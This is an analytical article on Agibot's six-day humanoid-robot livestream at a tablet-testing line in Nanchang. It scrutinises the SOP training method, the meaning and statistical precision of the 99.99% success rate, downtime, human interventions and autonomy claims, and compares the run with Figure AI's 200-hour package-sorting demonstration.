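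SOP is a system for moving data and updates, and it can work with different learning algorithms. The researchers tried two existing ones. HG-DAgger is a form of imitation learning in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the model learns to copy the correction. RECAP is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how well an attempt is going, marks the actions that turned out better than expected, and trains the model to prefer them.

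The main experiment used ten Agibot G1s, an earlier two-armed robot, and lasted three hours. Agibot's researchers had adapted π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, with about 160 hours of their own robot data, and all ten robots started from this adapted version.

| Task | Robots | What counted as success | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking groceries | 4 | the right item in the right place within the time limit | 200 |
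| Folding laundry | 3 | a T-shirt folded and on the stack within 500 seconds | 50 |
| Assembling boxes | 3 | a flat sheet folded into a box without errors within 300 seconds | 50 |

The grocery task had four variants, including one in which the robot had to open a freezer door. The researchers compared SOP with the starting model and with each algorithm alone, without the continuous exchange of data and updates. SOP with HG-DAgger did best, succeeding in 94, 96 and 98 percent of attempts on the three kinds of task. Both algorithms did better with SOP than alone, and SOP typically about doubled the number of attempts the robots completed per hour. In the laundry task, for instance, the robots had wasted time by repeatedly failing to grip the cloth, and training on those failures soon reduced them.

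The best results came from imitating human corrections rather than from reinforcement learning, so SOP's success rates are not evidence for the reinforcement learning that Zhang Long describes. RECAP fell furthest behind on groceries. The researchers think this is because progress is hard to estimate accurately across so many different objects. They also trained the progress estimator beforehand and did not update it during the experiment, which may have held RECAP back.

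A separate experiment tested whether more robots make the training faster. It used only the grocery task, with one, two or four robots. The last column below multiplies the time by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 173.6 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253.0 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 286.8 |

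The researchers call this speed-up near-linear, which seems generous. If it were linear, four robots would have needed about 43 minutes, not 72. Each additional robot helped less than the first, but using more robots also led to a better final result, probably because their experience was more varied.

For a model trained on half of the researchers' data, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 percent, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 percent. This supports the paper's central idea that a robot learns more from its own failures than from additional examples of success. Models that started with more training data also finished with higher success rates.

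These results are good for difficult objects such as cloth and cardboard, but a long way from factory reliability. At a 96 percent success rate, one attempt in 25 fails. If a single placement on the Nanchang line had that failure rate, 3,000 tablets a day would produce 120 failures. The samples are also small, and 48 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 87 to 99 percent. The hourly figures leave out the time people spent setting up the next attempt. The paper has stronger evidence of endurance, with more than 36 hours of continuous laundry folding and box assembly without a decline in performance.

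### Whether SOP ran in Nanchang

No source reports that Agibot used SOP in Longcheer's factory, although eight robots doing similar work would be a natural fleet to train this way. Agibot (2026) did not name a training method when it summed up the six days. 证券时报 lists the software that Agibot has built for such factories, including vision-language-action models and reinforcement learning, but not SOP. It does not specify which of these programs ran on the tablet line. SOP is best treated as a published Agibot method whose results come from other robots and tasks.

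There are also technical reasons for caution. The G1s in the paper used three ordinary colour cameras and a policy that controlled joint positions. The paper does not mention a force sensor, which the last part of the placement in Nanchang depends on. A G2 could use a general model to reach for the tablet and a separate policy to seat it, but neither company has described such a combination on this line.

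SOP also differs from the retraining Zhang Long describes, which happens away from the production line. Under SOP, the robots keep learning while they work, and their policy can change many times an hour. That suits a laboratory where people stand by to correct mistakes. Factory managers would have reason to hesitate, because an update that improved one placement could make another worse mid-shift.

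## What was counted as a task and as a success

At the end of the six days, Agibot reported totals of 64,828 tasks and 17,625 tablets, but it did not define a task or a failure. Both definitions affect what the 99.99% success rate means. Each tablet took several tasks, so one failed tablet in 10,000 is a better result than one failed task in 10,000. The published figures narrow the possible definitions considerably.

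### Why 3.68 tasks per tablet

Dividing the total number of tasks by the total number of tablets gives 3.68 tasks per tablet. A task was probably one tablet's visit to one test machine, from the belt into the cabinet and out again. If every tablet went through all four kinds of test, the robots would have had 70,500 tasks to do. They completed 5,672 fewer, or 8 percent less.

The April broadcast, which mostly covered one kind of test, supports this reading. Agibot counted 2,283 tasks, slightly fewer than the number of tablets the line would normally produce in that time. If it had counted picking up a tablet and placing it as separate tasks, the total would probably have been about twice as high.

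Several things could explain the shortfall:

- People may have loaded some of the machines, for instance while a robot was out of action. Eight percent of the work is less than the share of one robot in a team of eight.
- Longcheer may run one of the tests on only a sample of tablets. If the other three covered every tablet, the fourth would have covered about 68 percent of them.
- A tablet that fails an early test may skip the later ones. This can't be the main reason, because even if every such tablet failed its first test and skipped three, it would take almost 1,900 of them, or 11 percent of the output. That would be a terrible rate for finished tablets.
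- Some tablets were probably partway through testing when the count started or stopped. That might account for dozens of missing tasks, but not thousands.

Repeat tests would have the opposite effect, since a tablet that goes back into a machine adds a task. Agibot also says the robots took part in "more than 4 production workflows", which would widen the gap if a workflow means a test. Neither company has explained the ratio in its accounts of the livestream. The possibility that people filled in for the robots matters most for the success rate, because a tablet loaded by a person can't count as a robot failure.

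### Tablets or tasks

Agibot and Gasgoo both call the 99.99% a "task success rate". Zhang links the rate to tablets, reporting that the robots reached it after inspecting more than 17,000. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a video item for the Chinese paper Science and Technology Daily, gives the rate next to the output of 17,625 and omits the task total. 紫牛新闻 mixes the two counts, reporting 17,625 "operations" and a task success rate of 99.99%.

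Agibot may have counted tablets during the week and used the word "task" loosely at the end, although its wording should normally settle the matter. The company's figures for the first day, as 高 reported them, give the 100% success rate alongside 3,086 pieces, with no count of tasks. The one fault with a detailed public account also fits a count of tablets better.

### The two stacked tablets

According to 上观新闻, which has the fullest account, the fault began when communication between a robot and a test machine failed and the machine didn't close its door. This interrupted the test cycle. The tablet then failed to roll on to the next station, and two tablets ended up on top of each other. A person had to separate them.

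The robot reported the fault and automatically switched to another station. It returned to its job when the test machine was working again. This took about two minutes and had no obvious effect on production. The line averaged about 275 tablets an hour, so even a complete two-minute stop would have reduced output by only about nine tablets, and the other robots could keep working.

Whether the robot failed is debatable. Its arm didn't drop anything, and the door that didn't move was on a separate test machine, possibly another company's. But the robot and the test machine have to work together, and it makes little difference to Longcheer which of them caused the stacked tablets. The success rate fell from 100% to about 99.96%, so Agibot evidently counted the fault against its own robots, although it could have attributed it to the door.

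### How many failures there were

Agibot reported the rate to two decimal places. If it rounded normally, the true figure was between 99.985% and 99.995%, which means that between 0.005 and 0.015 percent of the attempts failed. Only a few whole numbers fit:

- 1 or 2 failures, if Agibot counted 17,625 tablets
- 4 to 9 failures, if it counted 64,828 tasks

Changes in the success rate during the week suggest that two tablets failed, but Agibot has not published the number of failures. The rate was still 100% at the end of the first day, after 3,086 tablets. If two tablets then failed together, the rate would round to 99.96% only if the total by then was between about 4,400 and 5,700. The line reached those totals on the second day, 24 June, probably in the afternoon. A reporter from 上观新闻 was in the factory that day, and the newspaper places the fault just after the livestream began. That is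 a slightly odd description of the second afternoon, but reasonable for a six-day broadcast.

Two failures also reproduce the recovery. The table is based on the assumption that the line produced the same number of tablets on each of the last five days.

| End of day | Tablets so far | Success rate with two failed tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 3,086 | 100% |
| 24 June | about 5,990 | 99.97% |
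| 25 June | about 8,900 | 99.98% |
| 26 June | about 11,810 | 99.98% |
| 27 June | about 14,720 | 99.99% |
| 28 June | 17,625 | 99.99% |

The robots didn't have to improve for the rate to climb. They only had to avoid another counted failure while the total grew.

A single failed tablet fits the reported rate less well. After 3,086 tablets without a failure, one failure could have lowered the rate only to 99.97% if Agibot rounded the figure. If Agibot cut off the extra digits instead, one failure early on 24 June would fit.

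The success rate is harder to reconcile with the accounts if it counts tasks. At the average ratio, the robots would have completed about 11,350 tasks by the end of the first day, so a rate of 99.96% would require at least four failed tasks. Two stacked tablets could perhaps produce four failures if each tablet also missed a later test, but nothing in the accounts suggests this. Two failed tasks out of 64,828 would give a final rate of 99.997%, which rounds to 100.00%.

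So the best guess is two failed tablets, both from the same fault, and a final rate of 99.989%.

### How precise the 99.99% is

After two failures in six days, the same robots could have none, or five, in the next six, even if their average failure rate stayed the same. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If the test were repeated 100 times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95 of those intervals would include the true rate.

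The simplest textbook method for calculating a confidence interval assumes that possible results form a symmetrical bell curve around the observed rate. *VoLo* (2026), a paper about controlling robots through long tasks, mentions a common rule that this is safe when the number of trials times the success rate times the failure rate is at least 5. For two failures in 17,625 tablets, the product is only 2. The method would put the upper end of the interval at 100.004%, which is impossible.

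*VoLo* uses the Wilson interval instead, which works for rates close to 0 or 100 percent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), on using language models to set up robot training, gives the formula:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The failure rate is easier to work with, so p is 2/17,625, or 0.0113%. The interval is centered on about 0.0222%, with 0.0191 percentage points on either side. The failure rate could therefore be between 0.003% and 0.041%, which corresponds to a success rate between 99.96% and 99.997%.

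The exact method, which is also standard, calculates the binomial probabilities directly and gives an upper end of 99.999%. The table uses it for the smallest and largest numbers of failures that fit Agibot's rounded figure.

| Failures | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 17,625 tablets | 99.994% | 99.97% to 99.9999% |
| 2 in 17,625 tablets | 99.989% | 99.96% to 99.999% |
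| 4 in 64,828 tasks | 99.994% | 99.98% to 99.998% |
| 9 in 64,828 tasks | 99.986% | 99.97% to 99.994% |

With two failed tablets, the long-run failure rate could be anywhere from one in 2,400 tablets to one in 73,000. At the line's usual volume, that ranges from more than one failure a day to about one a month.

The result for the Nanchang tablets is still very precise compared with most robot research, with an interval only 0.04 percentage points wide. *LLMs as MDP Designers* tests each method ten times per task, and its table shows that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot policies, also uses ten trials per task. It reports an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way for a success rate near 90 percent, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about individual tasks.

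Agibot published no confidence interval, but many researchers don't either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, criticises RoboArena, which compared robot policies at seven institutions over thousands of trials, for omitting confidence intervals and the number of trials per policy. In a worked example the review discusses, two policies get 20 trials each, and the one whose success rate is 18 percentage points higher still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse policy.

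One of Agibot's later figures may have this problem. In October the company presented results from a convenience store in Shanghai, where a G2 packed cooked food, fetched goods and restocked shelves. 上观新闻 reports that the robot's success rate for complete workflows rose from 28.6 percent on the first day to a steady 85.7 percent after the fifth. Those percentages match 2 and 6 successes out of 7. The robot may have run a larger multiple of seven workflows a day, but if it ran only seven, the Wilson interval for the later figure would be 49 to 97 percent.

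### Failures that come together

All these intervals assume that the trials are independent, so that one tablet's failure doesn't make the next one more likely. The two failures break this assumption, because the tablets were stacked and one communication failure apparently spoiled both. One fault in a week is very little evidence of how often such faults occur, and a bad cable or a faulty software update could cause fifty failures in an hour.

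The 17,625 tablets are good evidence about loading that kind of tablet into those machines. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many different objects the robot handled, not on repeated trials with the same object. A claim about tablets in general therefore depends on the number of models on the line, which Agibot's totals don't include.

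### Zero failures in 2,283 tasks

The April result of 100% is weaker evidence than the June result of 99.99%, because the April test was much shorter.

If the robots failed on average once in every 1,000 tasks, ten times the June failure rate, they would still have about a 10 percent chance of completing a 2,283-task shift without a failure (0.999^2,283 ≈ 0.10).

The rule of three is a shortcut for bounding the failure rate when n trials produce no failures. The rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. At a failure rate of 3/n, a run of n trials would have only about a 5 percent chance of no failures, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For April, 3/2,283 is 0.13 percent, so the broadcast supports a success rate of about 99.87 percent or better. The first day of the June livestream had no failures in 3,086 tablets, which supports a rate of about 99.90 percent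 or better.

A claim of 99.99% reliability needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support it. The tablet line would take around ten days to produce that many tablets, so an eight-hour shift was too short to support that claim, however well the robots worked.

### From one task to a whole tablet

If the 99.99% applies to tasks, the rate per tablet is lower, because each tablet has to get through several tasks. With four independent tasks, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9999⁴, or 99.96%. This figure matches the low point after the stacked tablets only by coincidence. Out of 17,625 tablets, about seven would have a failure somewhere in the section, compared with two if Agibot counted tablets.

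The effect is small here because the success rate is very high and the chain has few steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a broad study of AI in machines, gives an example with a larger effect. A process with fifty independent steps, each successful 98 percent of the time, succeeds only about 36 percent of the time.

One loading task contains several actions, such as lining up, gripping, turning, seating the tablet and taking it out again. If there are five actions and all are equally reliable, each has to succeed about 99.998% of the time for the task to reach 99.99%. Each action therefore has to be more reliable than the task as a whole, unless the robot gets another try.

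### Retries

Zhang Long of Longcheer says the G2 lifts a badly placed tablet and puts it down again. Agibot doesn't explain how it counts these corrections, but a company would normally count a tablet that ends up in its fixture as a success.

Allowing retries makes a large difference to what the success rate measures. Suppose a robot seats the tablet correctly in 99% of attempts and may retry once. If the attempts are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 times, so its success rate is 99.99%. If it may make three attempts, it can reach the same rate by succeeding in only about 95% of individual attempts. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, since a tablet that is crooked in the gripper may still be crooked the second time, so the robot would need a somewhat higher success rate per attempt.

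It is fair to count a placement as a success even if it took retries. People also nudge a part that doesn't fit at once, and where the tablet ends up matters more to a factory than how many movements it took. But each retry takes time, and a rise in retries is an early sign of a worn gripper or a misaligned fixture.

Retries would also be more useful than failures for comparing two versions of the robots' software. With one or two failures a week, Longcheer might need months to tell whether an update had helped. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes a statistical method for comparing robots on measures other than plain success or failure while results are still coming in. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case in which researchers needed 80 trials to establish a difference by success and failure alone, but only 18 with a continuous score. On the tablet line, such a score could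 include the number of attempts and the force on the tablet as it went in.

### What else the rate leaves out

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so time without attempts doesn't lower it, even if a robot stands still for an hour. In the two minutes after the door fault, the stopped test machine missed several tests that it would otherwise have run, but those tests never started and presumably don't appear in the count. A tablet that takes a minute longer than it should also still counts as a success, because the rate doesn't measure time.

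*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by Tommoro Robotics, argues that the success rate of single trials is not enough to judge whether a robot is ready for real work. It proposes two other measures, tasks per hour and the average time between interventions (moments when a person must step in). In its tests, robots repeat a job for an hour, and a cycle that exceeds its time limit counts as an intervention. The company's own model completed 124 tasks an hour in a real logistics job, with a success rate of 82.7 percent and an intervention about every 137 seconds, or more than 25 an hour.

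Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Nanchang. Tommoro's researchers object to trials in which people carefully reset everything before each attempt, because this keeps small errors from building up. The G2s worked on a moving line for eleven hours a day, and nobody arranged each tablet for them. But Agibot didn't publish how long the robots worked between interventions.

How human help is counted also affects the success rate. *Maintenance automation* (2025), which describes a robot that changes lubricant, counts a run as successful only if no human operator has to help. The stacked tablets would be failures under that rule, and Agibot seems to have counted them as failures too. It's less clear how Agibot counted smaller interventions, such as a person straightening a tablet on the belt before a robot reached it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends tracking the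 intervention rate together with the success rate, which would make such help visible.

The count also depends on what is blamed for a fault. Agibot accepted blame for a failure that began with a door, but the public figures don't include a rule for assigning blame in other cases. If a tablet fails its radio test because it sits crooked in the fixture, the software may record a successful loading and a bad tablet. If a conveyor jams, the robots may sit idle without a failure being recorded.

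*Physical AI* lists five things a robot evaluation should state: the workload, the initial conditions, the number of trials, the help allowed and the rule for stopping. Agibot did fairly well by this standard. The workload was ordinary production, on a line where the robots had worked since March, and the number of trials is public. Agibot also announced the six shifts in advance, so it couldn't choose to stop when the results looked good. But it didn't state what help was allowed or define failure.

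Yao Maoqing of Agibot said at the October event that productive robots need figures for success rate, cycle time and mean time between failures. Of these, Agibot's June announcement included only the success rate, although its other totals allow a rough estimate of the pace.

### What failure rate a factory would accept

Neither company has published the failure rate that Longcheer allows for this job, or the failure rates of the people and fixed arms that do similar work. The closest thing to a standard is a remark by Li Long of Longcheer, the customer, who told 上观新闻 that a success rate of 99.9% would already be very satisfying. That rate would mean ten times as many failures as Agibot reported, though Li may just have been rounding.

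TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoid took four months to improve from 90.2 to 98 percent at loading nuts in a car factory. It was then one percentage point behind human workers, which puts them at about 99 percent. Gasgoo gives a success rate of about 99 percent for a G2 system at the car-parts maker Joyson. Food-service operators typically expect more than 95 percent before they commit to long-term use, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

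The table compares these rates by applying each one to the tablet line, which averaged about 10,800 tasks a day. The calculations assume four independent tasks per tablet.

| Success rate per task | Source of the rate | Failed tasks per day | Tablets with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | minimum in food service | 540 | 81% |
| 98% | Xiaomi, loading nuts | 216 | 92% |
| 99% | G2 system at Joyson | 108 | 96% |
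| 99.9% | Li Long's remark | 11 | 99.6% |
| 99.99% | Agibot, if it counted tasks | 1 | 99.96% |

The jobs are too different to rank the robots, since seating a nut may well be harder than loading a tablet. But the table shows why a success rate that is good enough for a kitchen would be useless here. With 540 failures in an eleven-hour shift, someone would have to deal with a failed tablet every 73 seconds, and the factory could just have that person load the machines instead.

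The severity of the failures matters as much as their number. Eleven failures a day would be a nuisance if each took two minutes to clear and stopped one station, as the door fault did, but much more serious if each cracked a screen or stopped the whole section while dozens of people waited. A factory would therefore want separate figures for damaged tablets, wrongly sorted tablets and lost minutes, but Agibot's 99.99% combines whatever it counted into one number.

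## Continuous running, human help and what the livestream showed

A success rate doesn't measure how long a robot stands still or how much work people do to keep it running. Accounts of the Nanchang test address these matters by calling the test "continuous" and "autonomous". Both words describe the six days accurately only in a loose sense.

### "Continuous"

"Continuous running" can mean that a machine never stops, that it works throughout every shift, or that its separate runs add up to a large total.

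The robots in Nanchang stopped at seven every evening, so they never ran for more than eleven hours at a stretch, with thirteen hours off in between. The testing section ran for about half of the 131 hours between the first morning and the last evening. China Daily's phrase "continuous 24/7 prototype validation" therefore can't be right. It may come from claims about what the G2 can do. CnTechPost reported in April that the robot supports round-the-clock work in two shifts, and Agibot's manual lists 24/7 operation as a feature.

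"Throughout every shift" is a much better fit. The section ran for more than 64 of the 66 scheduled hours, or about 97 percent.

In the cumulative sense, the claim is true but weak, since 64 separate one-hour runs would give the same total. Leitech reports that Agibot also said eight G2s had run continuously for 105 days, which is exactly the time from 15 March, when the robots moved to the main line, to the end of the livestream. The 105 days are calendar days, and eight robots is probably too high for the full period, because eight G2s covered the whole section only from May.

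The nightly breaks may have hidden faults that build up slowly, such as a program that gradually fills the computer's memory or a camera that drifts out of alignment as the robot warms up. Restarting the robots each morning would clear many of these before anyone noticed them. Engineers could also use the thirteen hours off to recalibrate an arm or replace a worn gripper pad. Neither company has described what happened overnight. Such maintenance would be legitimate, but a factory running two shifts would have much less time for it.

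### Downtime below 4 percent

In July, Agibot reported that "downtime loss" at Longcheer was below 4%, but didn't define the term. As a rough check, if the section ran for more than 64 of its 66 scheduled hours, it lost at most 3% of that time, which is consistent with Agibot's figure.

The figure doesn't hold for every day. On 23 June the section ran about 47 minutes less than a full shift, a loss of 7 percent. Caijing published this running time the same evening, so someone may have taken the reading before the shift ended. If not, the other five days lost less than 15 minutes each on average, which is oddly little for an eleven-hour shift in which people have to eat. Either the workers took turns at meals, or the clock kept running while the line was stopped.

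Four percent of a shift is 26 minutes, in which the line normally produces about 120 tablets. The best estimate for failures is two tablets in the whole six days. So even a little downtime probably loses Longcheer more output than the failures do, although the success rate got most of the attention.

The section's running time also doesn't show whether individual robots were idle. If one of the eight stood still all day, the robots would lose an eighth of their combined working time, but the section would still count as running.

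### Batteries and cables

The companies' accounts of the livestream don't specify whether the G2s ran on batteries or from a cable.

With two battery changes per robot per shift, eight robots would have needed 96 changes over the six days, or one every 40 minutes across the section. Each change is quick, but someone has to be there with charged batteries.

According to Agibot, the charger delivers up to 821 watts, while the robot is rated at about 400. A G2 connected by cable could therefore run on mains power indefinitely and charge its batteries at the same time, as long as its base stayed in place. In the livestream, the robot switched to another station after the door fault. This might be evidence against a cable, because the robot can't have been charging if it drove there, but it may only have turned to a neighbouring cabinet.

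Agibot also sells a charging dock, which it says enables "unattended 24/7 continuous operation". The supplied charger takes at least two hours to fill empty batteries, and the dock may not be much faster. A robot that works for four hours and then leaves to charge for two is away from its post a third of the time. On that schedule, three robots could keep two posts staffed 24/7, though no single robot would work continuously.

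### "Autonomous"

"Autonomous" can mean that no one controls a robot remotely, that no one has to help it, or that no engineer has to look after it. The Nanchang robots meet some of these standards much more fully than others.

The robots were probably autonomous in the sense that nobody steered them. 证券时报 describes the work as fully autonomous, and none of the accounts of the livestream mentions teleoperation. The G2 can be teleoperated with an extra kit. Agibot says one operator can take turns controlling several robots, but recommends this for occasional jobs. The Nanchang section completed about 1,000 tasks an hour, far too many for one operator. Secretly steering all eight robots would have taken about eight operators per shift, and Longcheer, which had used the robots since March, would have known about it.

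The video can't rule out a milder form of remote help, in which an operator takes over for a few seconds when a robot gets stuck, because viewers would see only a robot that hesitated and then carried on. There is no evidence that this happened.

At least once, a person had to intervene to separate two stacked tablets. This contradicts the strongest version of Agibot's April claim, which CnTechPost reported as operation "without any human intervention". Another phrase from the same announcement, "minimal human intervention", describes the June test better. People may also have changed batteries or collected failed tablets, but a factory can schedule that work, whereas interventions are a problem mainly because they are unpredictable.

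The robots depended most on engineers, who have to train the software for each new setting. Agibot expects to stay involved even after installation. Its manual instructs customers to stop a malfunctioning G2 at once and call professional technicians, and not to maintain the sensors or control system themselves. Ordinary industrial machines often come with similar rules, but the cost of the robots still includes some of the repair technicians' time.

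Yao Maoqing of Agibot told 上观新闻 that his goal is for customers to buy a robot the way they buy a car and put it straight to work. The G2s in Nanchang had not reached that goal, since they needed about half a year of preparation and repair before the livestream.

### Sixty problems in a hundred days

The engineers did much of that repair work on the main line, where they fixed about 60 problems in the 100 days before the livestream. Besides the collisions between robots and the lost commands, 上观新闻 mentions changes in the surroundings that made a robot's estimate of its position drift. The newspaper doesn't specify the changes, but different lighting or a nudged conveyor could cause such drift in a robot that navigates by camera.

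Only the drift has much to do with how well a robot can handle a tablet. The collisions come from putting several robots close together, and the lost commands come from connecting them to other equipment. A laboratory test with one robot and a table would probably not have revealed either problem.

Sixty problems in 100 days is about one every 40 hours, a rate that would have produced three or four new ones during the six-day livestream. The public accounts describe only one in detail. This suggests that the rate had fallen, as it usually does when engineers fix the common faults first, but the evidence is weak because small problems may have gone unreported.

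The count also leaves out how often each problem occurred. A collision that happened twenty times before somebody fixed its cause would count as one problem, the same as a collision that happened once. So the number of stoppages can't be worked out from the 60 problems.

Fixing one fault did not necessarily eliminate others of the same kind. The door fault in June sounds much like the lost commands that the engineers had already dealt with, though it may have had a different cause. Li Long of Longcheer seemed relaxed about such problems, telling 上观新闻 that he wished they would all come out during the broadcast because each one brought the robots closer to real use.

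### Mean time between interventions

Total running time is a poor measure of how much help a robot needs. A robot that gets stuck every ten minutes can still reach 64 hours if somebody keeps freeing it. The mean time between interventions (running time divided by the number of interventions) distinguishes that robot from one that needs help once a week.

A factory can use this figure to work out how many people it must keep near the robots:

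people needed = robots × minutes per intervention / minutes between interventions

If each of eight robots needs help once an hour and each intervention takes two minutes, the robots occupy 8 × 2 / 60, or about 27%, of one person's time. The table shows other values for an eleven-hour shift, again with two minutes per intervention.

| Time between interventions, per robot | Interventions per shift, eight robots | Human work per shift |
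|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 528 | 17.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 88 | 2.9 hours |
| 11 hours | 8 | 16 minutes |
| 6 shifts | 1 or 2 | about 3 minutes |

If the robots needed help every ten minutes, the section would need two people just to help them, and a factory might do better to have those people load some of the machines themselves. If the robots needed help every eleven hours, someone who already works on the line could provide it in passing. In either case, the robots might have excellent success rates if the company counted tasks completed with human help as successes.

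Counting only the minutes also understates the burden. Eighty-eight interventions an hour apart for each robot would come at irregular times, about one every seven or eight minutes across the section. A worker interrupted that often couldn't do much else.

Agibot did not publish the number of interventions over the six days. If the stacked tablets required the only intervention, the section averaged about 64 hours per intervention, but one event is too few for a good estimate. Even if the true average were only about 13 or 14 hours, a 64-hour run would have at most one intervention 5 percent of the time. The result therefore supports an average of at least about 13 hours, little more than one shift. A month of ordinary production with a full log would give a much firmer figure.

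Agibot's 4% downtime figure can't replace such a log. In an eleven-hour shift, it could mean one stop of 26 minutes or thirteen stops of two minutes each. The long stop might need a specialist, while the short ones would keep someone close to the robots all day.

### Figure's 200 hours

Six weeks before the Nanchang livestream, the American company Figure AI had shown a much longer run. It began on 13 May 2026 in San José, California, according to Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating*. Figure planned one eight-hour shift and extended it when that went well. The robots worked for 200 hours and handled 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

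The robots were Figure 03s, which have legs and are about 1.7 metres tall. One robot at a time stood at a conveyor, where it found the barcode on a small package, picked the package up and put it barcode down. A battery lasted about four hours. When it ran low, the robot signalled for a replacement and walked to a wireless charger, and another robot took its place, so the station could work through eight nights without a break.

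The station therefore ran without a break, but no single robot did. If three robots shared the work equally, each worked about 67 hours, almost the same as a G2 that worked throughout its six shifts in Nanchang. The real average was probably lower, because more than three robots took part. Timm (2026), in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, mailing-list posts from the first days, notes that a robot called Rose replaced one called Frank on the second day. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, counts four robots by 15 May.

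The robots kept up their pace. They had sorted more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours, according to Jungco, and 88,000 after about 72, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours*. They averaged about 3.1 seconds per package on the first day and 2.9 over the whole 200 hours. If the software or the joints had been getting worse, the later average should have been slower.

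The robots worked at Figure's own headquarters, a much easier setting than a customer's warehouse. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, summarising a Business Insider report, quotes the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship explaining that the conveyor was a large loop. The same packages kept coming round, and one that a robot placed badly didn't go to the wrong city or delay a worker further along.

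### Failures and resets

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, reported zero failures, but viewers could see robots drop packages on the floor, knock one off the belt and place some with the barcode on the wrong side.

The two are compatible because Figure used "failure" to mean a breakdown. OODA Loop reports that the company planned to keep the stream going until a robot physically broke. According to Humanoid.guide, Adcock also explained that a stuck robot resets itself automatically, and that a robot with a hardware or software fault can leave for maintenance while another takes over. It is unclear why Frank left, but even if a fault was the reason, under those rules it would not have ended the run or counted as a failure of the station.

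A count of badly placed packages would be more comparable to Agibot's success rate, but Figure didn't publish one with its total. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Star as *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock gave a goal of 90 percent success at turning packages over for barcode scanning, which implies that the robots hadn't reached it yet. Even if only 1 percent of all packages had ended up wrong, Figure's robots would have made about 2,500 mistakes, compared with about 25 at Nanchang's failure rate. Figure's "zero failures" is a claim about hardware and endurance, so ranking it above Agibot's 99.99 percent would be a mistake.

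The endurance claim is still strong. By the rule of three, 200 hours without a breakdown of the station supports an average of at least 67 hours between breakdowns. Figure had the advantage of having spare robots and choosing when to stop. It kept extending the test while things went well, whereas Agibot had announced its six shifts in advance.

### The suspicion of teleoperation

Many viewers thought that people were secretly controlling Figure's robots. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) mentions numerous comments saying so in the livestream's chat. The main evidence was a gesture described in TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*, in which one robot seemed to touch its head, as a person might to adjust a virtual-reality headset.

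Adcock denied any teleoperation. He told Bloomberg that the robot moves its left hand up and out of the way whenever it turns left to fetch packages. That is a good answer because anyone with the recording can check it. A person adjusting a headset would move at irregular times, while a trained policy would tend to repeat the movement in the same situation. Regular repetition would remove the reason for suspecting teleoperation, though it would not prove that nobody ever took over. The policy could even have picked up the gesture from a human demonstrator.

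TechRadar's reporter also doubted the headset theory, partly on the grounds that Figure has no reason to lie. That argument is weak, because Figure needs customers and investors to believe in its robots, and Business Insider put the company's value near $40 billion. The length of the run is better evidence against the theory, since 200 hours of hidden control would have taken several operators working in shifts, all of whom would have had to keep quiet.

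The Nanchang robots attracted less suspicion of this kind, perhaps because they have grippers and wheels and look less like a person in a suit. But Agibot has much the same evidence against teleoperation as Figure: the company's word, a long video and the impracticality of faking it.

### The contest with an intern

Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern named Aime. Aime won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, a margin of 1.5 percent. ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reports that the robot took the lead around the fifth hour, after Aime took a bathroom break, and later lost it.

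The published averages, 2.79 seconds per package for Aime and 2.83 for the robots, are ten hours divided by the number of packages, so they include Aime's breaks. If those breaks totaled half an hour, Aime averaged about 2.65 seconds per package while working. The robots had no such gaps because they rotated about every hour, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*, so one person was competing with several machines.

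That is a fair way to compare stations, since a company that buys robots can buy a spare, but it is a less fair way to compare a person with a robot. The scores also include incorrectly placed packages, so it's impossible to tell from them who made more mistakes. Adcock said afterwards that a human would never win again. He may be right about this task, since robots don't tire and heise online reports that the contest was physically much harder on the intern, Aime. He had to stop after ten hours, while the robots could have continued through the night.

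### An earlier stream from Mianyang

Agibot had streamed factory work before either of these tests. In July 2025 it showed its A2-W robots, which also have two arms and wheels, working at a Fulin P.M. car-parts factory in Mianyang, Sichuan. The robots identified pallets and bins, planned their own routes and carried the bins to shelves for three uninterrupted hours, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots demonstrate industrial capabilities in live factory test* (2025). They had been in the factory for about a month by then.

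The newspaper reports more than 800 boxes per shift and two full shifts during the broadcast, with virtually no errors. Fitting that into three hours would mean one box about every seven seconds, which is very fast for robots that have to drive between stations, unless there were many of them. The 800 boxes may be the output of a normal working shift rather than what viewers saw.

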